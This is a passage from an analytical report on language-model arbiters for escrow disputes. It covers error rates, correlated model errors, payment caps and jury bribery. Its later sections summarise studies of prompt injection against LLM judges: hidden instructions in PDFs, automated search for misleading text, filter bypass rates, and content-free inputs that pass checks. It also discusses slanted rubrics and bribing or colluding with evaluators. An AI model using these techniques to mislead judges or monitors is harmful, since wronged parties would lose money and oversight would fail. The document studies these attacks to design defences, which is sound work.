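e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

If 10% of drafts are wrong, and the reviewer corrects half of those but makes 2% of the correct ones wrong, the final error rate is 6.8%, so the review helps. If the model improves until only 2% of its drafts are wrong and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the final error rate is about 3%, and the parties would be better off with the unreviewed drafts.

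Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), used a randomised trial in a Wisconsin county where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some bail cases and not in others. The recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm or a language model would have made them worse. This supports keeping a human in charge of such cases, though it gives little reason to expect a model's proposal to make the human more accurate.

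The AI Arbitrator's software requires the arbitrator to respond to the key issues before setting the amount of the award, which is meant to make the review more than a formality. Until a correction in July 2026, however, a fault let arbitrators move on to the amounts without finishing that step. The association also listed a remaining fault that could make the summary page wrongly show that the claimant had not submitted a position statement. An arbitrator who relied on the summary without opening the files might think the claimant had offered no argument.

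### Ten minutes for a $50 dispute

Even a careful reviewer may cost more than the dispute is worth. The AI Arbitrator's $2,500 fee exceeds the website's $2,000 price, and it would be fifty times the sum at stake in a $50 dispute.

A cheaper service would still have to pay for the reviewer's time. At the association's rate of $300 an hour, which JD Supra also lists for mass arbitration, $50 pays for ten minutes. That is enough to read a short complaint and a draft ruling, but probably not to inspect a whole website. Arbitova's 2% fee on $50 would bring in $1, enough for twelve seconds. On a $40,000 purchase, two hours of review would cost $600, or 1.5% of the price.

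Supporters of human decision can reply that people do not have to review every small case, as long as the losing party can appeal to a person. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 disputes of $50 each and charges a $10 appeal fee, which it refunds if the appeal succeeds. A party who has lost $50 gains on average by appealing if the chance of success exceeds one in six. If 1,000 parties appeal and each ten-minute review costs $50, the reviews cost $50,000 in total, or $5 per dispute across all 10,000. But holding the money during appeals would delay payment even for sellers whose buyers have no real case.

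Reviewing a random sample of cases can catch wrong rulings that people don't appeal because they don't realise the ruling is wrong or don't think $50 is worth the trouble. Reviewing 200 of the 10,000 cases for ten minutes each would add $1 per dispute. If 5% of the rulings were wrong and the reviewers recognised every error, they would find about ten, and the operator could estimate the true error rate at roughly 2% to 8%. The other 490 or so wrong rulings would stand unless the sample revealed a pattern that led the operator to reopen similar cases.

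People reviewing a sample of cases should decide each one before they see the model's ruling, or they may make the mistake the sample is supposed to detect. Deciding a case this way takes longer than checking a draft. An operator could also include deliberately wrong drafts in training cases, as Qazi and colleagues did with medical advice, and count how many each reviewer corrects. The American Arbitration Association could run the same test on its arbitrators and publish the result alongside its savings figures.

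## How far a menu and a payment limit bound the loss

Checking a sample of rulings shows how often an arbiter is wrong. The damage also depends on how much money each wrong ruling moves and whether the errors are scattered or occur together. A menu and an escrow balance limit the damage in a single case, but they limit the combined damage much less when many cases go wrong for the same reason.

### The loss from one ruling

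The loss from a ruling is the gap between the payout the arbiter ordered and the payout that was due. If r is the amount ordered for the seller and d is the amount the seller should have received, the loss is

L = |r − d|.

When an escrow holds x and its contract can pay only the buyer and the seller, r and d both lie between 0 and x, so L cannot exceed x. For the $2,000 website, the menu can produce these losses:

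| Ruling | Seller was due $2,000 | Seller was due $1,500 | Seller was due $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $0 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Refund, or unresolved with a refund by default | $2,000 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Split equally | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |

Splitting the escrow equally by default limits the error to half the escrow, but the error is exactly half whenever one side deserved everything. Suppose the escrow is $2,000, and the seller deserved the full amount in 30% of unresolved disputes and nothing in the rest. A default refund would then lose $600 on average, and a default split $1,000. The split lowers the worst possible loss but usually raises the average, unless both parties often deserve a share.

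The bound must include every sum that depends on the ruling. In Schwartzbach's contract, where each side adds a wager, an honest seller who loses forfeits the price and the wager. If the wager equals the price, one wrong ruling on a $2,000 website costs that seller $4,000.

### From one dispute to 10,000

Consider an arbiter that decides 10,000 disputes of $200 each and errs in 5% of them, sending the whole $200 to the wrong party each time. The expected misallocation is

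10,000 × 0.05 × $200 = $100,000.

If the errors are independent, the total will fall between about $91,000 and $109,000 in 95% of such batches. An operator can plan for that, for example by adding $10 to each dispute's fee and compensating people who prove a ruling was wrong.

The contract limits the loss in each case to $200, but a single flaw that works in all 10,000 cases exposes the full $2,000,000. Such a flaw could be a phrase that misleads the model or a software update that swaps the codes for "release" and "refund".

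Weaker correlations between errors also make the total loss more variable. If the errors in any two disputes have correlation ρ, the variance of the total over n disputes is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. Across 10,000 disputes, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation about tenfold, from roughly $4,400 to $44,000, while the expected loss stays at $100,000. An operator who knows the error rate precisely may therefore still be unable to estimate how large the loss could be in a bad month.

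### Why adding models helps less than it seems

Using several models might help, because a flaw in one might not affect the others. GenLayer relies on this assumption in arguing for larger panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it with nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

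All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges with the same error rates would have produced fewer than one such case. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the 71.8% of its best member. With an average error correlation ρ of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges was

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

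Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this figure above about 2.6. A third of the test items came from the ones that people disagreed on most, so the test resembles contested escrow cases more than routine ones.

Newer models make fewer errors, but their errors coincide more often. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five weaker open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority was still right slightly less often than that of the three (91.5% against 93.3%), so independence alone is a poor reason to choose a judge.

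The effect on escrow can be large. Suppose a contract pays only when two models agree, and each errs in 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases, or 25 of the 10,000 disputes. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in

0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.9%

of cases, or about 291 disputes. The misallocation rises from $5,000 to about $58,000.

Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations amounted to about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a second developer's model helped more than adding a second prompt. But none of these studies tested panels against someone deliberately looking for an input that misleads all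 the models.

### A daily limit and its price

A limit on total payments per period caps the loss even if every model on the panel fails. Suppose the contract lets the arbiter's rulings move no more than $20,000 a day, enough for 100 of the $200 disputes. If a flaw affects every case and someone finds it after three days, the loss is at most $60,000 instead of $2,000,000. In general, if the limit is C dollars a day and someone finds the flaw after D days, the loss is at most C × D dollars.

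This figure depends on how the contract counts days. If the limit resets at midnight, a flaw that starts at 11 p.m. and lasts 72 hours spans four calendar days and can move $80,000. A rolling limit over the previous 24 hours avoids this. The limit also has to cover both refunds and releases, since a flaw may favour buyers.

If nobody finds the flaw, the same arbiter can misdirect the whole $2,000,000 in 100 days without ever exceeding its limit. Checking a few rulings would reveal a flaw that reverses all of them, but one that affects only 10% is harder to catch. A reviewer who checks five rulings a day, and recognises an error on seeing it, has about a 41% chance of finding an affected ruling on the first day and about a 79% chance within three days.

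This protection delays payments to honest users. Suppose 90 disputes arrive on a normal day, and a busy sale brings 300 at once. The contract pays 100 that day and leaves 200 queued. Each later day has room for only ten more than the usual 90, so the backlog takes 20 days to clear. A seller who won on the day of the sale could wait weeks for $200 that nobody contests any longer.

A troublemaker could cause the same delay on purpose by opening 100 disputes between accounts they control. The payouts would use up the day's $20,000 limit, and the troublemaker would get all of the money back except the fees. An operator can reduce the problem by letting a person approve queued payouts above the limit, but that adds review costs on the days with the most cases.

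### How the error rate changes what people claim

An arbiter's mistakes also affect which claims people bring. Suppose a party must stake a wager w to claim an amount x before an arbiter with error rate e. A false claim wins x with probability e and otherwise loses w, so the wager deters it when its average gain, ex − (1 − e)w, is negative. An honest claim is still worth making when its average gain, (1 − e)x − ew, is positive. For the $2,000 website and a 10% error rate, these conditions reproduce Schwartzbach's range of wagers, about $222 to $18,000.

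Schwartzbach's main theorem shows that when the wager equals the price, any dishonest choice leaves a party at least x(1 − 2e) worse off than the honest one, where x is the price and e is the arbiter's error rate. For the $2,000 website, that margin is $1,600 at a 10% error rate and $400 at 40%. Schwartzbach also shows that no other scheme of rewards and penalties would work if the arbiter is wrong half the time or more. With a coin toss as the arbiter and a wager equal to the price, honest conduct is no better or worse than cheating.

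One step in the original proof looks odd because it counts the item's value as a gain for a buyer who complains falsely only if the complaint succeeds, although a buyer who has received the item keeps it either way. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, apply a stricter test that removes this problem and get the same lower limit for the wager.

A party might also gain by deploying another smart contract that commits it to a threat. In one escrow design for digital goods, a seller could commit to withholding the item unless the buyer agreed to reject it after delivery and so lose a deposit. Schwartzbach's escrow contract resists such threats because the arbiter might rule against the seller who made them.

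The result assumes that both parties care only about their average gain in money and accept e as an upper limit on the arbiter's error rate. It also assumes that the buyer values the item at more than its price, that the seller values it at less, and that fees are negligible.

Real people will probably violate the assumption about money first. Few freelancers would stake $18,000 to defend a $2,000 invoice, whatever the average gain. A $300 wager is more realistic and still works, since at a 10% error rate a false claim loses $70 on average and an honest one gains $1,770.

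The assumption about fees is less likely to hold in small disputes. In Schwartzbach's extended theorem, the fee for each step is subtracted from the margin. In a $50 dispute with a 10% error rate, the margin is $40, so the guarantee no longer holds if the fee is $40 or more.

When the arbiter is a language model, the assumption most likely to fail is that the error rate e also limits how often a dishonest party wins. Suppose a seller has found a way to win 60% of the cases it should lose. Deterring that seller would take a wager above $3,000, but an honest buyer who knew the odds would complain only if the wager were below $1,333. No wager meets both conditions, even if the arbiter errs in only 10% of cases overall.

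### The cost of buying a jury

Three designs published in 2026 include attempts to quantify the remaining loss. Accord, Schuh's jury system, uses human jurors who deposit a stake and lose part of it if they vote against the final ruling. Schuh advises that applications submit only disputes worth less than the cost of capturing the jury, either by bribing jurors or by buying enough of the stake to control who serves, whichever is cheaper.

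Each appeal in Accord brings a larger panel, from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and finally 31. An attacker who wants to keep a wrong ruling in place has to buy a majority every time. If f is a juror's fee, s the penalty for voting against the final ruling and m the number of appeals, the bribes for a dispute that starts with three jurors come to at least

2(2^(m+1) − 1)(f + s).

Schuh's example of a $2,000 escrow dispute has a fee of $5 and a penalty of 200 units of stake. If one unit is worth a dollar, the costs are as follows:

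| Appeals by the wronged party | Jurors to bribe in total | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $410 |
| 1 | 6 | $1,230 |
| 2 | 14 | $2,870 |
| 3 | 30 | $6,150 |

Bribing the jury therefore costs more than the $2,000 at stake only if the wronged party would appeal at least twice. Those two appeals require payments of $75 and $155, part of which is a refundable bond. Schuh acknowledges that nothing forces a losing party to appeal and that an attacker could pay the victim to let the deadline pass.

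Buying stake gives an attacker a chance of controlling each panel. With 40% of the stake, the attacker would hold a majority on about 35% of three-person panels and 13% of 31-person panels. With 60%, the figures are 65% and 87%, so appealing to a larger panel helps the attacker.

The ceiling also applies only to individual cases, while a stake majority gives its buyer control of every dispute before the same pool of jurors. If buying the majority cost $50,000 and the pool had 100 open disputes of $2,000, each dispute would be far below the ceiling, but their total of $200,000 would be four times the ceiling. An operator should compare the cost of capture with the total value of the pool's open disputes.

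### A bond for damage that recovery leaves behind

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) deals with agents that damage data while doing permitted work. Before an agent may act, its operator registers a contract that names the data the agent may touch, how that data will be recovered, a compensation formula with a maximum, and a bond locked in advance. After a failure, software first tries to undo the damage. Signed records of the action and the recovery then determine how much the bond pays for any damage that remains. Anyone may challenge the claim within a set period, and claims with incomplete evidence go to an arbitrator.

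The researchers tested the design on simulated deletions from a Postgres database, with faults they inserted themselves. The contract capped each payout at $1,000 and required a bond of ten times that amount. They measured harm in units of one deleted row:

| System | Harm done | Restored | Compensated | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Recovery only | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
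| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Escrow run by one company | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Bonded Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Across ten versions of the test, the bond system left 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) less uncompensated harm than recovery alone. In the run shown here, payments accounted for 1,198 of the 2,530 units saved, and the other 1,332 came from harmful actions the system blocked.

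The blockchain did not reduce the loss, since an ordinary company applying the same payout rule kept the loss just as low. Bindschaedler and colleagues value the blockchain mainly because it prevents the operator from refusing to pay.

In their test, the shared bond fully covered bursts of up to eight simultaneous failures, but fell 2,983 units short when 16 occurred at once. In another test, claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged them, which raised the uncompensated harm from 3,782 units to 18,853.

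Such a bond would be hard to extend to an arbiter's rulings, because the payout formula needs a record that establishes the damage, and no record shows what a disputed website was worth. A bond could cover faulty execution, as when software refunds the buyer after the arbiter finds for the seller, because the finding and the payment are both on file. Even then, the operator would do better to hold the money until the appeal period ends. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude irreversible transfers from their scheme, and a completed escrow payout is usually irreversible.

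### Ten refunds of $100

A limit based on payment size gives people a reason to split large payments into smaller ones. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues refunds for several shops with the same owner. The insurance contract charges nothing on the first $100 in each account or session, and half of anything above that. If the owner spreads $1,000 in refunds over ten new sessions, $100 in each, the charge is zero. If the contract instead charges half of the total under the same owner, it collects $500 however the owner divides the refunds.

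Chen proves that no way of dividing the refunds lowers this charge, provided the contract can identify everything the owner controls. Chen's companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), shows that splitting actions within a single insured account gains nothing either. Identifying everything an owner controls is hard because a person can create any number of blockchain addresses, and Schuh concedes that Accord cannot detect whether two jurors' keys belong to the same human.

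Splitting an escrow job into smaller ones can defeat some limits but not others. A daily cap on the total an arbiter may move still works, because ten rulings of $200 count the same as one of $2,000. But a dishonest seller could avoid a rule that sends every dispute above $500 to a human reviewer by dividing a $2,000 website job into five jobs of $400. Staged payment, which supporters of fixed menus recommend as a way to reach fairer outcomes, divides jobs in the same way. The operator can keep the benefits of staged payment by applying the threshold to the total of all jobs between the same two parties, though a seller with several accounts could still avoid review.

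Chen also considers an operator who declares a reliable model but runs a cheaper one. If the false declaration saves $200 in charges and the insurer detects it 30% of the time, the penalty must be at least $200 / 0.3, or about $667, to deter this. The same problem arises when an arbiter's operator names one judge in the contract and uses another, and no penalty is large enough if nobody can detect the switch.

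### Losses outside the escrow

A payment limit does not bound the time a party loses. A seller who wins after a month gets the $2,000 but may have missed rent or turned down other work to gather evidence. Tighter limits add to these losses because they hold back correct payouts along with wrong ones.

A ruling can cause much larger losses when it also affects a reputation record. If a wrong refund at Abba Baba lowers a designer's score and two clients with $5,000 projects choose someone else, the designer loses $10,000 in business on top of the $2,000. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reputation damage out of their scheme because nobody can set a credible upper limit on it in advance. An operator can at least make the score change provisional until the appeal period ends and reverse it if an appeal succeeds, but this won't bring back clients who have already hired someone else.

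Other contracts may also rely on the ruling. Anyone can read a final ruling from Accord, so an insurer's contract could pay a buyer $20,000 whenever a supplier loses a dispute. A wrong ruling would then cost the insurer ten times the $2,000 escrow limit on the website. Such connections also give people a reason to corrupt the arbiter. Bribing an Accord jury costs $6,150, which is too much to spend on winning a $2,000 escrow but could be worthwhile for someone who has bet $50,000 on the result. The parties may not know about the bet. Contracts that act on someone else's ruling therefore need their own payment limits, and a longer delay than the escrow's if the ruling might still change.

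### What loss records would have to show

Most of the figures for these designs come from formulas, invented examples and simulations. Schuh reports that Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, but that count does not measure how many were decided correctly. In 2020, Schwartzbach noted that nobody had studied Kleros' error rate empirically.

Operators of live systems could supply the missing evidence by publishing, for each ruling, the amount in escrow, the payout ordered, the model version and any later correction. Corrections alone would understate the losses, so independent reviewers would also have to decide a random sample of cases again. To judge a daily limit, outsiders would need to know how long the first bad payout went undiscovered, how many correct payouts the limit delayed, and for how long.

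A few hundred reviewed cases would give a fair estimate of the ordinary error rate. Shared flaws are harder to measure because they are rare. A system that suffered one every four months on average would still have about a 5% chance of going a year without any, so one clean year is not enough to confidently rule out a rate that high. If 20 separate systems each had a clean year, the highest rate that could not be confidently ruled out would fall to about one flaw per system every seven years. This assumes the systems fail independently, so 20 operators who all use the same model would provide much less evidence.

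## Whether a party can steer the choice within the menu

A flaw that misleads an arbiter may be deliberate. A dishonest seller does not need a payment to a stranger's account, because "release" already sends the seller the $2,000. A fixed menu, like the action-selector pattern, does not stop a party from steering the model toward an action on the menu.

The buyer can hide an instruction in the brand guide or the complaint, and the seller can hide one in the website. Either party can also argue a weak case well or submit only the documents that help its case. Outside the record, either can bribe or secretly control whoever runs the arbiter. A filter that catches every hidden instruction would not stop a bribe, so each method needs its own defence.

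### Hidden instructions on trial

In the simplest experiment, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025, *Too Easily Fooled?*) gave six models PDF files containing questions with obvious answers, such as whether 1 + 2 equals 3. Some files also contained a line telling the model which answer to give, printed either in black or in white that a person could not see on the page. GPT-4o followed the line in both colours, even when the line named an answer that was not among the options. A contract with a fixed menu would have rejected those answers but accepted GPT-4o's other wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly despite the white line but usually followed the black one.

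Models that reason at length before answering did better. OpenAI's o3 was right in nearly every file, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still followed the visible line on some questions. A one-sentence warning to disregard misleading instructions in the file protected GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because Guo and colleagues report a single answer for each combination, their results show that the attack can work, but not how often.

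Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how often attacks succeeded against five judges. Each judge did four tasks, including comparing chatbot answers and reviewing code, with 50 items per task. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. The table compares a direct instruction with an automated search, in which software repeatedly revises the planted text based on the judge's responses.

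| Judge | Direct instruction | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

When an arbiter can return only pass or fail, the share of attacks that changed the verdict matters more than how far they raised a score. With automated search, that share was 26.3% for GPT-4 and 24.1% for Claude 3 Opus. If an attack worked a quarter of the time, a seller who deserved to lose the $2,000 would gain $500 on average by trying it, and the attempt costs almost nothing unless the contract penalises it.

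Success also depended on the task and the attacker's access. Automated search succeeded in 51.8% of code reviews, compared with 68.7% of judgements about which answer people would prefer. Attackers who could only submit material for judgement, as a seller can, succeeded in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 68.5% for those who could alter the judge's instructions. A fixed prompt in the procedure manifest is meant to prevent attackers from altering those instructions.

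### Why the success rates disagree

Other experiments give very different figures. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) describes a test in which two small judges chose the better of two answers. Adding random text to one answer flipped 1 to 2% of verdicts, adding a plain instruction flipped about 5%, and adding text tuned to the judge flipped 31 to 32%. The researchers tested no defences or larger models. Their 5% for plain instructions is far below the 60% that Maloyan and Namiot report for Llama 3.2, a model of the same size. Part of the gap may come from counting score changes as successes, and part from the wording of the instructions.

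An attack's success rate can vary widely with the conditions. The developers of one method, JudgeDeceiver, reported success rates of 89 to 99%, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies. When Maloyan and colleagues tried the method on their two judges, it flipped 23 to 24% of verdicts. The survey also describes a comparison of 15 attacks on 12 models, in which changing only the judge's prompt template changed its resistance by up to 40 percentage points. An escrow operator therefore cannot look up a single success rate for language-model judges, because the rate depends on the model, prompt and task.

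The judges in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted better than the small open models, and o3 resisted better than GPT-4o, so an arbiter built on a 2026 model will probably ignore many of the plain instructions that worked in these experiments. This improvement is less reassuring against automated search, because an attacker can rerun the search on each new model. Guo and colleagues used one fixed instruction and did not search for text that would mislead o3.

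### Steering without an instruction

A submission can mislead a judge without giving it any instructions. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, checked answers against a reference solution. Inputs with no real content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, passed as correct in up to 80% of cases for some combinations of input and test. A filter that looks for commands would find none in these inputs. A checker of this kind could approve a nearly empty website, although a program that counts pages would catch such a crude fraud.

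Skilful argument is harder to police because parties are entitled to argue. The seller might explain at length that the second typeface "extends" the brand's visual language, which is neither a command nor a checkable lie. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from information because a text can make a model more likely to choose an action without making that action any better. The problem can therefore be measured by comparing two statements that contain the same facts. If the better-written one wins more often, the difference is due to presentation.

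Selective evidence can be accurate in every detail. If the wrong typeface appears on three of the website's 40 pages, the seller can submit screenshots of the other 37. A complete dated copy of the site in the evidence record exposes the omission if the arbiter examines all of it. This remedy doesn't work for a phone call or email that only one side has a record of. In that case, the burden of proof decides the outcome, and the party who needs the missing evidence loses.

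A party can also steer the arbiter before a dispute arises, by drafting the criteria. Al Masoud and colleagues report an experiment in which software made small edits to a judge's written rubric and kept only versions that still performed well on a standard test. On other material, the edits reduced the judge's accuracy by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics as better written than the originals. A seller who reads a manifest carefully, or tries it on someone else's sample cases, may therefore miss a slanted rubric. The seller is more likely to find the slant by running the proposed judge on past jobs whose correct outcome is known.

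### Filters, typed fields and separate readers

The most direct defence is to search submissions for planted text before the judge sees them. Maloyan and Namiot tried three filters. One flagged statistically unusual passages, one matched phrases common in injected instructions, and one used a model trained to recognise attacks. Between 32% and 67.5% of attacks got past a single filter, depending on the filter and the attack. Between 18.5% and 42.1% got past all three combined.

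A contract could deter parties from planting instructions by ruling against anyone whose submission a filter flags, but false alarms make this dangerous. If 20 sellers in 1,000 disputes planted instructions, a filter that misses 42% of attacks would catch about 12. If it also flagged 5% of the other 980 submissions, 49 honest sellers would be penalized too. A person should confirm the attack before anyone forfeits money.

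Typed fields remove most of a submission's text instead of searching it for hidden instructions. A program converts each submission into a form that accepts only dates, numbers and choices from a list, and the judge reads the form. Della Penna calls this step hardening and suggests keeping a party's persuasive language visible to people without treating it as official evidence. For the website, a browser can report which typeface each page displays. The judge then receives forty page numbers and forty font names, which leave no room for a hidden instruction.

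This works because measuring a typeface requires no judgement. If the contract asks whether the site "feels consistent with the brand", another model has to read the pages and fill in the field, and the seller's text can mislead that model instead. A seller can also enter a false claim in a typed field, such as "buyer approved by phone: yes", without injecting any instructions, so the judge still needs a reason to believe the entry. The form may also leave out the detail that explains an unusual but honest case.

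The map-reduce pattern also limits the damage by having separate runs of the model read the seller's file and the buyer's. A hidden instruction in the website cannot make the model ignore the complaint, because the run that reads the website never receives the complaint. The instruction can still distort that run's account of the website, which is the most important evidence here, so the pattern protects the verdict less well than it protects the buyer's submission.

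Asking which party's account fits the evidence better may also be safer than asking for a mark out of ten. Al Masoud and colleagues describe experiments in which short phrases inflated judges' scores for single texts much more reliably than they changed comparisons between two texts. Comparisons are not safe on their own, since the 31 to 32% of verdicts that Maloyan and colleagues flipped were all comparisons.

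### Judges from different families

Panels gave the best results in Maloyan and Namiot's tests. Against automated search, a panel of five models with different architectures reduced the attack's success rate to 26.8%, and a panel of seven reduced it to 19.3%. Panels with mixed architectures also resisted better than panels of models with the same architecture. The researchers give individual results for only five judges, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from voting and how much from adding stronger models.

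If planted text misleads each of seven judges 35% of the time, independently, it wins a majority only about 20% of the time, so voting helps. If it misleads each judge more than half the time, it succeeds more often against the panel than against a single judge. Text tuned to one model tends to work less well on others. In the same tests, attacks developed on open models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in only 22 to 35% of attempts. But a manifest names every judge in advance, so a seller can search for text that works on the whole panel.

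The unanimity rule in *RFC* makes a panel protect one party better than the other. Suppose there are three judges, the default is a refund, and either party has a 35% chance of misleading each judge. A dishonest seller, who must mislead all three, succeeds about 4% of the time, while a dishonest buyer, who needs to mislead only one, succeeds about 73% of the time. An operator who tests only attacks by sellers will not notice this weakness.

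### Buying the evaluator

Nobody needs to mislead a model if its operator will submit the desired ruling. In their survey, Mao and colleagues describe four ways to corrupt an evaluator, as ERC-8183 calls the arbiter:

| Scenario | How it would work in the website dispute |
|---|---|
| Bribery | The seller pays the evaluator outside the contract to approve the site |
| Many identities | One person registers a large number of evaluators, so that the selection process is likely to pick one of them |
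| Collusion | The same person secretly runs the seller and the evaluator |
| Substitution | An attacker sees the appointment of an evaluator on the blockchain before it is final and gets their own appointed first |

There is less evidence for these scenarios than for injection. Mao and colleagues consider theft of escrow through collusion more speculative than most of the attacks they list, and the only direct support they cite is two protocol documents, not a recorded theft. The buyer, who chooses the evaluator under ERC-8183, can profit from a corrupt one too, so a seller should find out who controls the evaluator before starting work.

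Mao and colleagues suggest making evaluators post a bond that they lose for misconduct. To deter a $500 bribe when the chance of punishment is 10%, the bond must be more than $5,000, by the same calculation as Chen's penalty for a falsely declared model. Someone must also decide that the ruling was corrupt, which is difficult when the dispute was over whether a design matched a brand.

Choosing evaluators unpredictably at random prevents substitution and makes it harder to bribe the selected evaluator in time. But random selection gives little protection if registering is free. An attacker who runs 30 of 100 evaluators has a 30% chance of selection, and can raise it to 93% by registering another 900. The survey also proposes secure hardware that can certify what an evaluator ran. This would expose an operator who ignored the model and typed in an answer, but it would also certify a faithful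 run on doctored evidence.

Statistical monitoring needs many cases. If honest evaluators approve 80% of jobs and a corrupt one approves 85%, a monitor needs about 470 of the corrupt evaluator's rulings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then, the evaluator could have taken bribes in more than 20 cases. The estimate assumes that every evaluator receives a similar mix of disputes, since an honest evaluator given easier jobs would also approve more of them.

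### Keeping an adviser from grading its own report

Some escrow designs pay outsiders for evidence or expert opinions, which gives them a reason to influence the arbiter too. Suppose the website contract pays an independent designer to report on the typefaces, and pays her more if a later check agrees with her. If the model doing the check reads her report, she can earn the higher fee by writing persuasively. Della Penna's proposal, settlement factorization, lets the report influence the ruling on the $2,000 but keeps it out of the check that sets her pay. That check would rely on the site, the brand guide and other people's reports.

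In practice some influence may leak through, for example because the model doing the check has seen a summary of her report. Della Penna calls the result of the check the label and measures the leak by ε, the largest gap in the probability of any result between the actual check and a reference check that her report cannot affect. L is the difference between her highest and lowest possible pay. The leak can reduce her financial advantage from honesty by at most

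2Lε.

With L = $100 and ε = 0.05, the limit of 2Lε is $10. It is twice Lε because the actual check may both undervalue an honest report and overvalue a dishonest one, each by up to Lε. If honesty was worth $30 more to the designer than her best lie under the reference check, it is still worth at least $20 more under the actual one. Della Penna proves that no smaller limit holds in general.

The designer may also have an outside interest in the ruling. Honest reporting remains her best choice if

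γ > D + 2Lε,

where γ is its advantage under the reference check ($30 here) and D is what she could gain from the ruling itself. A $500 bribe from the seller breaks the condition. Raising all her payments would restore it, but they would have to grow more than 25-fold, to a range of over $2,500 for a $2,000 website. If ε were 0.15 or more, higher pay could not restore the guarantee at all, because the possible reward for manipulating the check would grow as fast as the reward for honesty.

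Random audits can reduce the leak. With ε = 0.2 and no bribe, the possible loss is $40, which exceeds the $30 advantage. Using the reference check in more than a quarter of cases brings the loss below $30, as long as the designer cannot predict which cases will be checked. Labeling two runs of one model "judge" and "auditor" would not achieve this, since Della Penna notes that separate prompts to the same model can share biases and context.

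The bound is of little use for the buyer and the seller, because their interest in the ruling is the escrow itself. For the seller, D is $2,000, and the seller's website has to influence the decision because it is the evidence. Della Penna also does not solve collusion or multiple identities, and the paper proposes experiments but reports none. Factorization could therefore protect the pay of experts or challengers around an arbiter, but the arbiter would still need other defences when reading the parties' own documents.

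### Paying people to break the arbiter

An operator can still adapt the measure ε to the parties by comparing two versions of a case file with the same facts, one plain and one written to manipulate the judge. If the manipulation raises the chance of "release" from 10% to 15%, it is worth 5% of $2,000, or $100, to the seller. To estimate this number for an escrow service, the operator needs closed disputes from real contracts, used with the parties' consent, in which independent experts have agreed on the right outcome. It cannot be estimated from success rates on arithmetic questions or chatbot answers.

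Researchers could then assign people to the side that deserves to lose and pay them whenever the arbiter rules in their favour. One group would argue honestly from the facts in the file. A second group could add any text that a real party could submit. The difference between the groups' success rates would show how much planted instructions and other tricks add to ordinary advocacy. Comparing the honest group's results with rulings on a plain version of each file would show the effect of advocacy alone. Half the attackers should play the buyer, to show whether the default rule makes one side's task easier.

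The test should also let attackers adapt. A fixed list of known attacks measures only whether the defences detect those attacks, while a dishonest seller with a published manifest can rehearse against the named judges for days. Test attackers should be able to do the same, with the filters, typed fields and panel all in place, and researchers should repeat the test whenever the operator changes a model. If 300 independent attempts on different files all failed, the true success rate would probably be below 1%, making an attempt worth at most $20 to the seller of a $2,000 website. A rate near 25% would make the fixed menu a poor defence for anything but small sums. The size of the prize for attackers also matters, because text that works on every case before the same arbiter is worth far more than one escrow, and people competing for $50 may not look hard enough to find it.

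## Whether models decline to decide when they should and repeat their choices

An arbiter can make a ruling the evidence doesn't support even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Suppose the evidence about the $2,000 website is inconclusive, and the agreed default is a refund. If the model answers "release" instead of "unresolved", the seller gets $2,000 that the parties had agreed to return to the buyer. If it answers "refund", the money goes to the right person, but the record wrongly shows that the seller failed.

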